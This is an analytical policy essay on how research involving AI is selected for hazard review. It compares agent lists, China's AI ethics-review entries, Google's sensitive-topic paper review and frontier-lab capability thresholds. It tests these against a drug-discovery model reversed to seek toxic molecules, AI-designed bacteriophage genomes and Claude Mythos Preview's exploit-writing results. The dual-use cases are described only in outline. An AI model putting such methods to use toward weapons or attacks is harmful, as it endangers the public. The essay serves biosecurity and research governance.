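The case for a list is mostly practical. Two people who check a proposal against 15 named agents will nearly always reach the same answer, in minutes and without training in biosecurity. The researcher knows the answer before applying for funding, and an auditor can check it later against the laboratory's stock. Needing no training matters because many scientists know little about biosecurity. Tim Stearns of Stanford University told the National Academies that a biologist could work at a very high level with essentially no engagement with dual-use concerns.

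However, work can easily fall outside a list, whether or not anyone intends it to. A team can study an unlisted relative of a listed virus or use a new technique that involves no listed organism. Sharma and colleagues note that the output of biological AI models, such as a novel protein, falls outside rules based on agents, since it has no name to look up. Wain-Hobson welcomes the 2026 policy's separate treatment of the uncertain cases because he thinks no number of lists can cover everything biology might produce.

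Defining risk by outcomes closes that loophole, but outcomes are much harder to judge. Someone has to predict an experiment's result and then its consequences for society, and under the 2026 policy the investigator who wants the grant does this first. Sandia specialists Duane Lindner and Winalee Carter warned in 2017 that scientists' enthusiasm can lead them to overstate the benefits of their work, while a lack of specific information about threats leads them to discount the risks. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will themselves create a risk by weakening preparation for future outbreaks.

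Within six weeks of the policy's release, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria for DGOF that both experts and AI reviewers could apply. Such criteria would restore some of the agent list's clarity without tying the rules to particular microbes.

The seven effects changed little from 2012 to 2026, less than the list of 15 agents did. This is a reason not to use the domains of frontier safety frameworks alone to trigger review. A domain such as "cyber" or "biological and chemical" is like the agent list without the effects, and it is far broader than 15 agents. Rules closer to those of 2012 would pair each domain with a few stated effects, such as making an attack work against systems that now resist it, and would flag a project only if it matched both a domain and one of its effects.

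## Two topic lists already applied to AI research: China's ethics review and Google's paper review

China and Google have both used lists of subjects to select AI research for extra review. China's list has been in force since December 2023 and covers universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies. Google's list, which a news report revealed in December 2020, covered papers by its own staff. Both lists apply before a project has results, and neither depends on a model's tier. But Chinese officials wrote their list to address ethics and public order, and Google wrote its list partly to protect its reputation. The lists are therefore better evidence of how a topic trigger operates than of whether it can find dangerous papers.

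### China's three AI entries

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued jointly with nine other bodies, require an ethics review for research on people or animals. They also require one for any other research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An annex then lists seven kinds of research that need a further review by outside experts. The first four are biological or medical, such as growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells. The other three concern AI. Translated from the Chinese, they cover the research and development of

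1. human–machine fusion systems with a fairly strong influence on people's subjective behaviour, psychology and emotions, life and health;
2. algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and society and guide social consciousness; and
3. automated decision-making systems with a high degree of autonomy, for settings with risks to safety, personal health and the like.

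Each entry pairs a kind of system with an effect or a setting, much as the American rules of 2012 paired an agent with an effect. The third entry, for example, would cover a system that sets patients' drug doses by itself, because it is highly autonomous and works in a risky setting. It would not cover a program that plays chess unaided, which is highly autonomous but hurts nobody if it loses. Nor would it cover software that highlights suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, which works in a risky setting but leaves the decision to a person.

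The wording is much vaguer than a list of microbes, though. Two committees could easily disagree about what counts as a fairly strong influence on behaviour. A committee also has to predict from a proposal whether the finished system will be able to mobilise public opinion. Capability thresholds require the same kind of prediction, but here there is no test to run later. The Chinese text joins mobilising opinion and guiding social consciousness with a word that normally means "and", while the English translation of the 2023 rules has "or". A petition website that brings people together without changing what they think would be covered under "or", but perhaps not under "and".

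All three entries cover the development of systems, so a paper on a new way to make existing chatbots ignore their restrictions would probably not match any of them.

### Who decides, and when

The institution's own ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list. A listed project then goes through these steps:

1. The project's leader submits a plan to the committee, with the possible risks, the precautions and the form in which the team will announce its results.
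2. The committee gives a preliminary opinion, normally within 30 days. Approval needs two-thirds of the members present.
3. If the committee approves, the institution applies to the provincial authority or national ministry responsible for the field.
4. That authority sets up a panel of at least five experts, from the project's field and from areas such as ethics and law. Two-thirds of the panel must agree on an opinion, and the institution normally gets an answer within 30 days.
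5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion. It then checks on the project about every six months, compared with every twelve for ordinary projects.

The work may not begin until the project has passed both reviews, and the authorities can penalise an institution that goes ahead anyway. A project is therefore flagged before the team builds anything, early enough to change the experiment as well as the write-up. The researchers must also report changes to the plan that may alter the risks, so the committee can review the project again.

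The expert panel mainly adds independence. Members of the institution's committee cannot sit on it, and the experts must declare any direct interest in the project. They check whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks and precautions reasonably, and they can overrule a committee that was too lenient. If the committee fails to recognise a listed project, the experts never receive the file and cannot correct the mistake. They also do not see projects that the committee rejected. A researcher who thinks a rejection was wrong can appeal, but only to the same committee.

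The committee also has a reason to read the list narrowly. Listing a project adds about a month and doubles the number of later checks, and the institution that bears the extra work and delay also funds the committee. To limit this pressure, the rules require the institution to let the committee work independently and to include members from elsewhere. They do not provide for random audits like those the United States introduced in July 2026, which would show how often committees wrongly leave projects off the list.

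### The AI rules of 2026

In August 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate rules for AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), ten government departments adopted the final regulation on 20 March 2026 and issued it in early April with immediate effect, though it is still labelled a trial.

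The final version, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), keeps the three AI entries almost unchanged. The details applicants provide are better suited to AI and include the algorithms, data sources, planned tests and expected user groups. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Institutions without a suitable committee can use new regional service centres, which may carry out either the ordinary review or the expert review of a project, but not both.

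A change that is less burdensome for institutions, an exemption from expert review, could affect the trigger more. China's rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI already require registration, filing or approval for some AI systems. If those procedures include ethical requirements, the project may skip the expert panel. 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the industry ministry's explanation of the regulation, justifies the exemption as a way to reduce the compliance burden on companies. The 2023 rules had a similar exemption for government approvals in general. Many systems that can mobilise public opinion are recommendation feeds or public chatbots, so the exemption could remove a large share of the projects that the second entry would otherwise send to experts.

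The government is still building the committees and centres that the regulation relies on. In May the industry ministry started a pilot programme in provinces and cities with national zones for AI innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Its tasks include helping institutions set up committees, trying out the service centres and improving how reviews are reported. On 26 August, 姜 (2026) reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* that the ministry was organising ethics reviews in several cities.

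### How many projects the list catches

No count of AI projects on the list appears to be public. The government should be able to produce one, since institutions must enter every approved project on the list in a national register within 30 days and report on these projects each year. That count would still omit projects that committees failed to recognise as belonging on the list.

The closest evidence is about the committees. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026) surveyed 313 Chinese institutions between May and July 2024, about half a year after the rules took effect.

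| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Share with an ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 100% |
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% |
| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% |

Only 17 of the 89 companies had a committee, and only four of those committees had at least the required seven members. Yet 84 companies said they assessed the risks of their projects in some way, so most presumably did so without the committee that is supposed to compare a project with the list.

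The 72 companies did not necessarily break the rules, because a company must have a committee only if its research touches sensitive areas, and it can ask another institution's committee to do the review. The survey covered institutions that had received national grants in biomedicine and health, where ethics committees are familiar. Companies that work only on AI have less of that tradition, so their figures may be worse, though the 2026 regulation may since have improved them.

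赵 (2025) argued in a law-journal article, *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, that ethics review in China is often a formality and that its scope, standards and procedures for AI are vague. He proposed making review committees compulsory only for institutions in sensitive fields. The number of projects flagged by a topic trigger may therefore depend as much on how seriously institutions take the list as on what is on it.

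### Google's sensitive topics

Google's list applied only within the company. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), which drew on internal messages and interviews with researchers, described a new procedure for papers on "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult the company's legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing one. Google already reviewed papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets, and the new procedure added another round of review.

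The topics included face analysis, sentiment analysis (working out people's feelings from data) and the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. A fuller version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), added a more miscellaneous group:

- bias in Google's own services;
- the oil industry, insurance and telecoms;
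- China, Iran and Israel;
- COVID-19 and religion;
- home security, location data and self-driving vehicles; and
- systems that recommend or personalise web content.

The list makes more sense as a guide to where Google might get into trouble. According to an internal page quoted by the reporters, Dave and Dastin, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Three employees said the policy started in June 2020. Google declined to comment on the story.

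In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. One draft paper warned that recommendation systems, which YouTube and other services use to choose what each person sees, could spread disinformation, produce discriminatory results, narrow the range of content and increase political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The published version said instead that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diverse content.

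As a trigger, the list had some merits. Researchers could apply it before they started, without estimating any risk. A few of its subjects also overlap with real hazards, since someone could use face analysis or location data to track a dissident. But recommendation systems alone are a large research field, and most papers on them wouldn't help anyone cause serious harm. The manager also intervened too late to change anything but the wording.

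### Six months for strategic papers

A later Google policy restricted papers more openly for competitive reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research and that its policy changes preserved its teams' ability to publish.

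The trigger here combines a subject, generative AI, with a judgement about a paper's strategic value, which depends on what rivals could do with the paper. Hazard reviewers would ask what attackers could do with it. Some papers would raise both concerns. A cheaper way to train a powerful model would interest a competing laboratory and might also let a criminal group build something it could not previously afford. But a way to make chatbots slightly faster could have strategic value and be harmless, while a method for finding toxic molecules could be dangerous even if competitors had no use for it.

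A fixed delay is also a poor response to many hazards. Six months gives a supplier time to repair a software flaw that a paper reveals, but a paper that explains how to make a poison more stable is just as useful to a poisoner after the delay.

### What the lists would catch

To show how the two lists differ from the domains in frontier safety frameworks, the table matches a few invented projects to the wording of China's AI entries, the topics Reuters reported and the frameworks' main domains.

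| Project | China's AI entries | Google's 2020 topics | Framework domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that designs toxic molecules | No | No | Biology and chemistry |
| A tool that finds and exploits software flaws | No | Only for some targets, such as home security | Cyber |
| An agent that runs AI experiments by itself | Probably not | No | AI R&D |
| A recommendation system that changes political opinions | Yes | Yes | Manipulation, in Google's framework |
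| A system that sets patients' drug doses unaided | Yes | No | No |
| A test of Google's search engine for racial bias | No | Yes | No |

China's AI entries would miss the three projects that the frameworks are most clearly designed to cover. The agent that runs experiments is the least certain of these, because a committee might regard a powerful AI laboratory as a setting with safety risks. The toxic-molecule project could still need an ordinary ethics review because it may endanger health, but the AI entries would not send it to the expert panel. Google's 2020 list would also miss the three projects, understandably, since few people at the time expected a language model to write working exploits.

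Neither list measures uplift. China's entry on public opinion depends on what a system can do, not on how much it adds to the social networks, bots and advertising tools that a propagandist already has. A model could satisfy the reviewers on fairness, transparency and privacy and still be very useful to that propagandist once its weights are public. Reviewers must weigh a project's risks against its benefits, which leaves room to consider misuse, but the rules do not tell them to compare the system with existing tools. Google's topics do not mention what a system can do at all.

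The names of framework domains have the same weakness, because uplift appears only in the capability thresholds. A laboratory that borrowed only the names would have a more relevant list than Google's, but its reviewers would still have to work out what makes a paper dangerous.

### Who reviews, and on what grounds

The Google cases support the objection that an employer who controls a topic trigger will use it to protect its business. Google put criticism of its own services on the list, gave public relations staff a role in the review, and asked authors to make its technology look better. The reported changes to the recommendation paper did nothing to reduce uplift, because dropping a warning about disinformation does not hinder propagandists and gives readers less reason to be on their guard. But the evidence covers only a handful of papers that became known because people complained.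 It does not show how often reviewers interfered, or whether they also asked for sensible changes that went unreported.

Much of the damage came from the review rather than the trigger. Google could have sent the same recommendation paper to specialists in online manipulation and let them object only to material that would help someone cause serious harm. They might have asked the authors to leave out a technique for manipulating the system, but they would have had no grounds to object to the tone. A topic trigger can therefore serve a legitimate purpose inside a company if specialists do the review and the rules limit what they can demand.

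That reply is partly persuasive, but the list still matters. A study of bias in Google's search results does not need review by a specialist in severe harm. If managers can add any topic to the list, they can delay embarrassing research even when the reviewers are fair, because authors have to wait for the review. Taking the topics from a published safety framework would make this harder to do quietly, although the company also writes the framework and can revise it.

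China's rules offer some protections that the reported Google procedure seems to lack. Committee members must withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest, the committee must give reasons when it rejects a project, and the expert panel for a listed project comes from outside the institution. These protections mostly guard against approving projects too easily, which would benefit a company that wants to launch a product. Google's reviewers instead had commercial reasons to restrict what researchers wrote. A laboratory could have both problems, approving dangerous but profitable work quickly while holding up harmless criticism.

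Outside reviewers also have their own interests. The American translators of the 2025 draft described one of its aims as confirming that AI does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The entry on mobilising public opinion covers both a disinformation bot and an app that helps people organise a protest. Moving the decision from an employer to a government would not make such a trigger a neutral test of hazard.

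One way to check the grounds for a decision is to ask whether they would still apply if the paper were about a competitor's product. The request for a positive tone clearly fails this test. In a disputed case from the Financial Times report, an employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it delays publication to give the affected company time to fix them. In both accounts, DeepMind withholds the same kind of paper for a while, but for different reasons. Giving a company time to fix a flaw is a hazard reason, and it would apply equally to a flaw in Google's own model. Avoiding the appearance of retaliation is a business reason, even if it is a sensible one.

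A company is entitled to withhold papers to protect trade secrets or for other reasons unrelated to safety. But it could make that decision separately from the hazard review, and require hazard reviewers to state in writing which harmful use they fear and which part of the paper would aid it. Authors would then know whether to remove a dataset or argue with the business side. The company could also report how many papers it withheld as dangerous, excluding those it withheld for their commercial value.

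Requiring written reasons would not stop a determined employer from withholding papers, since "this could help attackers" is easy to write about almost any paper on a powerful model. Someone outside the company would have to read at least a sample of the withheld papers to check whether the reasons are sound. China's expert panels show that outsiders can review unpublished work under a duty of confidentiality, but those panels have state authority. A conference or funder would have to persuade the company to share the papers it least wants competitors to see.

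## A toxicity model and AI-designed phage genomes: testing the biology and chemistry domain

Biology and chemistry should be the easiest domain for a topic trigger, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cover it and a project on viruses or poisons is easy to recognize. Two projects test how much such a trigger helps a reviewer. A small drug company briefly made its software search for poisons instead of medicines, and published an account in 2022. Another group of researchers used AI to write the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, built the viruses, and reported in September 2025 that some of them worked.

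### What the thresholds measure

OpenAI defines the category broadly, as a model's ability to accelerate and widen access to biological and chemical research, including by helping with laboratory work. Almost any useful scientific model can do some of that. Its thresholds within the category are much narrower, as are Anthropic's and Google's. Each threshold concerns what a model enables someone to do, and most give a baseline for what that person could do without it.

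Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, names its two thresholds after the weapons they cover, non-novel and novel. The company's system cards, which report its tests of each model, call them CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's wording was still current in late October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

| Threshold | Who gains the ability | What the model enables | Compared with |
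|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself when connected to equipment | For the expert, developing a highly dangerous new threat; for the model, making a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish | No baseline given |
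| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and using them | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and using a new weapon at least as damaging as COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
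| Google, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| Google, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The earlier text focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database that tracks company policies. The new text focuses on whether a model can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the two versions could classify a research tool differently. For example, software that halves the time a competent team spends choosing molecules could meet the earlier threshold but not the new one, because it helps an expert-backed team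 without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

Suppose a university group proposes to train a model that predicts which changes make a protein toxin more stable. Anyone can tell from the title that this is biology. To know whether the model would reach High, someone would have to test whether novices could use it to make a threat that they couldn't have made with the tools of 2021. That test requires a finished model and probably novice participants.

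Even then the answer could be unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness across the twelve companies that had published frameworks. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

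OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model that was exceptionally good at designing poisons but mediocre at biology might therefore stay below High.

### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used machine learning to look for new drugs. Its software generated molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted activity against a disease and penalizing predicted toxicity. This was normal practice, and *Role of AI in empowering and redefining the oncology care landscape*, a review of AI in cancer care, treats toxicity prediction as one of the standard uses of AI in drug design.

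A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons then invited the company to speak at a conference about how someone could misuse such software. As an experiment, Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed the model to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) reports that in under six hours the model produced about 40,000 molecules that met the score the team had set. These included known nerve agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic, but the team didn't make any of them.

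The 40,000 figure counts molecules that the company's own software rated highly. Nobody tested them, so the share that would really be so toxic is unknown. A design is also a long way from a weapon. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination, and the six-hour run dealt only with design. The paper was alarming because the team had to change so little.

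For the four questions, this work counts as two projects. The first was the ordinary search for drugs. The researchers wrote that they had never thought about misuse before the invitation, so a proposal would have described diseases and patient safety. A topic trigger that covers only weapons-related chemistry would not have fired. A trigger based on OpenAI's broad definition of the category would have fired, but also on most of the world's AI drug discovery.

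The second project was the reversed search, in which the researchers knew what they were looking for. Any sensible topic trigger would have flagged it if someone had applied one. But the reversal was a small change to existing software, and few companies would write a proposal for a change like that. The important decision was whether to run the search, because it produced the list of molecules within a few hours. A flag at submission could still have kept the molecules or the code out of the paper.

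This differs from the mousepox case, in which a harmless aim led to a dangerous result. The American duty to stop when a result looks dangerous comes too late if a team's aim becomes dangerous before it has results. China's requirement to report risky changes to a plan fits better, but it only helps if the project was already under review.

A trigger that paired the domain with an effect, such as "chemistry, and looking for more toxic molecules", would have separated the two projects, because it describes the reversed search but not the original one. The company could have applied that test without estimating uplift, as long as someone thought to apply it again when the aim changed.

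No tier trigger could have applied to either project. The toxicity paper came out about eighteen months before Anthropic's first framework, and even today none of the three frameworks would cover a company of this kind.

### Sixteen working viruses

When the second case began, nobody knew whether a complete genome written by an AI model would produce anything that lived. Genome language models learn patterns in DNA much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and can then write new sequences. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes one of them, Evo, as having 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learning from 2.7 million microbial genomes. Its successor, Evo 2, came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. The Evo 2 team had designed a yeast chromosome and some small bacterial genomes, but only on a computer, as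 McCarty noted in *AI-Designed Phages*.

Samuel King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University tested this on bacteriophages (phages), viruses that infect bacteria. They posted their preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025. *Science* published a revised version the following August, titled *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

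The team used both Evo models to write complete genomes for phages that would infect chosen bacteria, with a small phage called ΦX174 as the template. Biologists know ΦX174 extremely well, since its genome was the first DNA genome to be sequenced, in 1977. The team could therefore see how far the models had departed from nature. They tried roughly 300 candidates, and 16 produced viable viruses, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*.

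Some of the 16 killed the gut bacterium *E. coli* faster than ΦX174 does. One had an evolutionarily distant protein for packing DNA into its shell, which King and colleagues confirmed by electron microscopy. Mixtures of the new phages also overcame *E. coli* strains that resist ΦX174. Science News reports three such strains, while Drug Target Review's account of the published version reports two.

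The team took two main precautions before the laboratory work began. First, it chose viruses that cannot infect people. King (2025) gave safety and feasibility as reasons for this choice when he announced the preprint. Second, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, the developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the models' training data. They did this when training Evo, before anyone used it to design these phages.

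When the researchers proposed the project, they knew they planned to make new viruses with AI, and they had evidently thought about the danger, since both precautions respond to it. But they did not know whether any genome would work. A reviewer estimating the model's capability from the proposal could have guessed anything from complete failure to easy success.

A topic trigger would have applied at once, because "we will design viral genomes" falls within biology on any reading. The 2012 US rules would not have covered the project, since ΦX174 is not one of the 15 agents they list. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational work, but that exemption would not have applied because the team built its designs. The project might still have fallen outside the policy if its risk to society was too small.

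The tier trigger could not apply because the models had no assigned tier, and the results do not place them at any of the six thresholds. The phages are new, but they infect bacteria, and turning 300 genome designs into 16 working viruses took laboratory skill that a novice would lack. A hazard review might still have been worthwhile, because the same approach could one day work for viruses that infect people.

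A flag at the proposal stage would have come before the laboratory work and publication. Reviewers could have assessed the phages quickly, but they would have needed more time to consider how much detail to publish and whether the gaps in Evo's training data would still protect anyone once others could train the model further.

Such questions were of limited use by the time *Science* published the paper. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reported experts' calls for protection against misuse, but the preprint had already been public for almost eleven months.

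### Why neither model had a tier

Specialised scientific models mostly come from outside the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes scientific literature, cites a 2026 review that found 58 studies developing genome language models. CAS also counted 88 documents on designing genetic sequences with AI, of which 74 were journal articles and eight were patents. It concluded that the field is "still academic literature".

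Extending the frameworks to these developers would not solve the problem, because the thresholds fit their models poorly. Much of the concern about chatbots is that they can explain things to a beginner, answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes. Evo returns only strings of DNA letters. A beginner would get little from these, so Evo could stay below the High threshold on every test and still be very useful to an expert who knows how to use them. The company that reversed its toxicity penalty had similar software, which produced molecules but no instructions.

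OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closer, because it covers help to experts and models connected to equipment. Google also tests its models with extra tools attached. A general model that could operate Evo skilfully might therefore be placed in a higher tier because of what the two could do together, but that tier would apply only to the general model. A trigger based on it would flag a team that asked a chatbot to run Evo but miss a team that designed the same virus by running Evo itself.

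### Ratings for biological tools

Two proposals from 2025 would give specialised models something like a tier. In *Dual-Use Capabilities of Concern of Biological AI Models*, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues use what biologists have learned about dual-use experiments to identify which capabilities of biological models should cause similar concern. They want developers to prioritise capabilities that could lead to very large harm, such as a pandemic, and to test for them before releasing a model. Because the scheme rates capabilities, it applies to models from any laboratory, including future models.

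The other proposal rates individual tools. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They grouped tools by function and assessed how much each tool's capabilities could aid misuse, how mature it was, and how accessible it was. The ratings are meant to show governments and developers which tools need attention first.

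The two would work quite differently as triggers for research review. The index resembles a list of model tiers, so a researcher could look up a tool before starting. If King's team had been able to find a high rating for Evo, a tier trigger could have flagged the project at the proposal stage. But like the companies' tiers, the index cannot cover a model that a project has yet to build or retrain.

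A form could ask whether the team is trying to give a model any of the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues emphasise. This question would be closer to the seven effects in the American rules than to a tier. Researchers could answer it before training anything, at least when the capability is the purpose of the work, but their answers would not reveal a capability that emerged by accident.

Both schemes concern biology, so software that designs small poisonous molecules would probably fall outside them. An equivalent scheme for chemistry would also have to account for toxicity models, which help drug companies avoid the same substances a poisoner would look for. The 2022 reversal did not require more capable software. Before the reversal, a rating based on how the company used the software would have been low. A rating based on what the software could do would have been high, but many ordinary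 drug-discovery tools would then deserve the same rating.

### Whether the subject is enough

Since tiers contributed nothing in either case, a laboratory might reasonably drop them for biology and chemistry and rely on the subject alone. Biological projects are easy to recognise because they involve organisms, sequences or compounds that the researchers have to name, and the researchers usually work in biology departments or with people who do. Even a computer scientist with no biology training, serving on a conference committee, could see that a paper on phage genomes belongs in the domain.

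But a trigger that covered the whole domain would be far too broad, because it would send models of tumour growth and crop disease to the same reviewers as a new virus. Even Sharma and colleagues' much narrower keyword search matched 4.5 per cent of biology preprints.

Narrower subjects greatly reduce the amount of reviewing. CAS counted 88 documents on AI-assisted design of genetic sequences, of which only eight concerned whole genomes and chromosomes. One specialist could read eight papers in a few days. The figures cover one organisation's collection in a young field, and CAS warns that they are too small to show a growth rate, so there could soon be much more to review. Even so, "designs complete viral genomes" looks like a workable topic trigger, unlike "biology".

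The difficulty is deciding what else to list. Writing a subject that covers King's project is easy now that the project is well known, as is naming more toxic molecules after reading about the reversed search. Someone drafting the list in 2020 might have written "influenza" and "nerve agents" and missed both the phages and the drug software. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' frameworks contain almost nothing on how to identify risks outside their predefined categories, so a list borrowed from them would have the same gap.

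Phages also show how awkward the boundaries can be. An effects list copied from the American rules would flag a good part of phage research, because the effects that worry reviewers in an animal virus are often the goal of a phage project. Researchers want the virus to infect new bacteria and to kill bacteria that have become resistant. *Phage Therapy in Plant Disease Management*, a review covering 110 years of such work, describes AI tools that only sort phages by type and predict how bacteria will resist them.

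Exempting viruses that infect only bacteria would remove many false alarms, but it would also exempt King's paper. Whether that is a mistake depends on how well the method would transfer to other viruses. Scientific American used the 1918 influenza virus as an example. A model might need data on influenza viruses to recreate it, or might be able to do so from a general collection of viral genomes, which would be harder to guard against. Berke, an expert the magazine interviewed, said that nobody has a good sense of how quickly these design abilities are improving.

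On present evidence, it seems better to review phage projects only when they design complete genomes. This would add a handful of papers to review, most of which a virologist could clear quickly. The Gavi article, written by engineers, argues that there are good reasons for this research to continue, and a short review would not stop it.

Timing is the stronger reason not to rely on one check of the phage proposal. The project's most far-reaching precaution was the decision about which viruses Evo would learn from, and the developers made it when they trained the model. A reviewer who first saw the work as a phage project could not have changed that decision. Reviewers could influence it only if the plan to train a generative genome model triggered a review, even though the only biology in that plan might be a list of databases. This would not overwhelm reviewers, because most of the 58 studies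 in the 2026 review were about models that score or summarise sequences rather than write new ones.

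## Vulnerability research with Claude Mythos Preview: testing the cyber domain

Software security already handles dangerous findings through a routine called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who discovers a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers could use, first tells the software's maintainers and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. In April 2026 Anthropic had thousands of vulnerabilities to report at once, because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found them within a few weeks. The company published an account of the work, but withheld nearly all of the flaws and limited access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, but only Anthropic's work involved flaws in software that people use.

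### Cyber thresholds at the three companies

OpenAI defines its cybersecurity category as a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations for both defence and attack. But its thresholds, like Google's single cyber threshold, concern attack. Several of these thresholds refer to exploits, which are programs or techniques that use a flaw to attack.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
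|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles that now limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" automatically, or by finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" in the same way |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention; or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
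| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice, but its cyber thresholds depend mostly on what the model can do on its own. Evaluators can test this by letting a model attack a practice network, though they still have to judge whether the network was "reasonably hardened". Google's threshold is harder to test because someone has to estimate expected harm.

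The current version of Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated R&D. Anthropic does test its models' security skills, but the system card for Mythos Preview lists those tests separately from its framework tests. A comment on the LessWrong forum, under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, quotes the card's statement that the decision against general release "does not stem from" the framework's requirements. Anthropic therefore restricted a model because of its cyber skills without putting it in a cyber tier.

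### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it to selected organisations through a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

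Anthropic worried less about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called their greatest concern in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic had asked its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit a set of Firefox flaws that Mozilla has since fixed, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

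On the day of the announcement, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a long technical account of how they directed the model and how it scored on internal tests. They discussed several flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also explained step by step how the model had turned some publicly known flaws into working attacks.

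Carlini and colleagues did not name the affected projects or give technical details for the more than 99 per cent of flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed. For some of these flaws, they published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document, but changing a single letter would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic releases the document, readers can use the hash to check that the company already had the finding in April.

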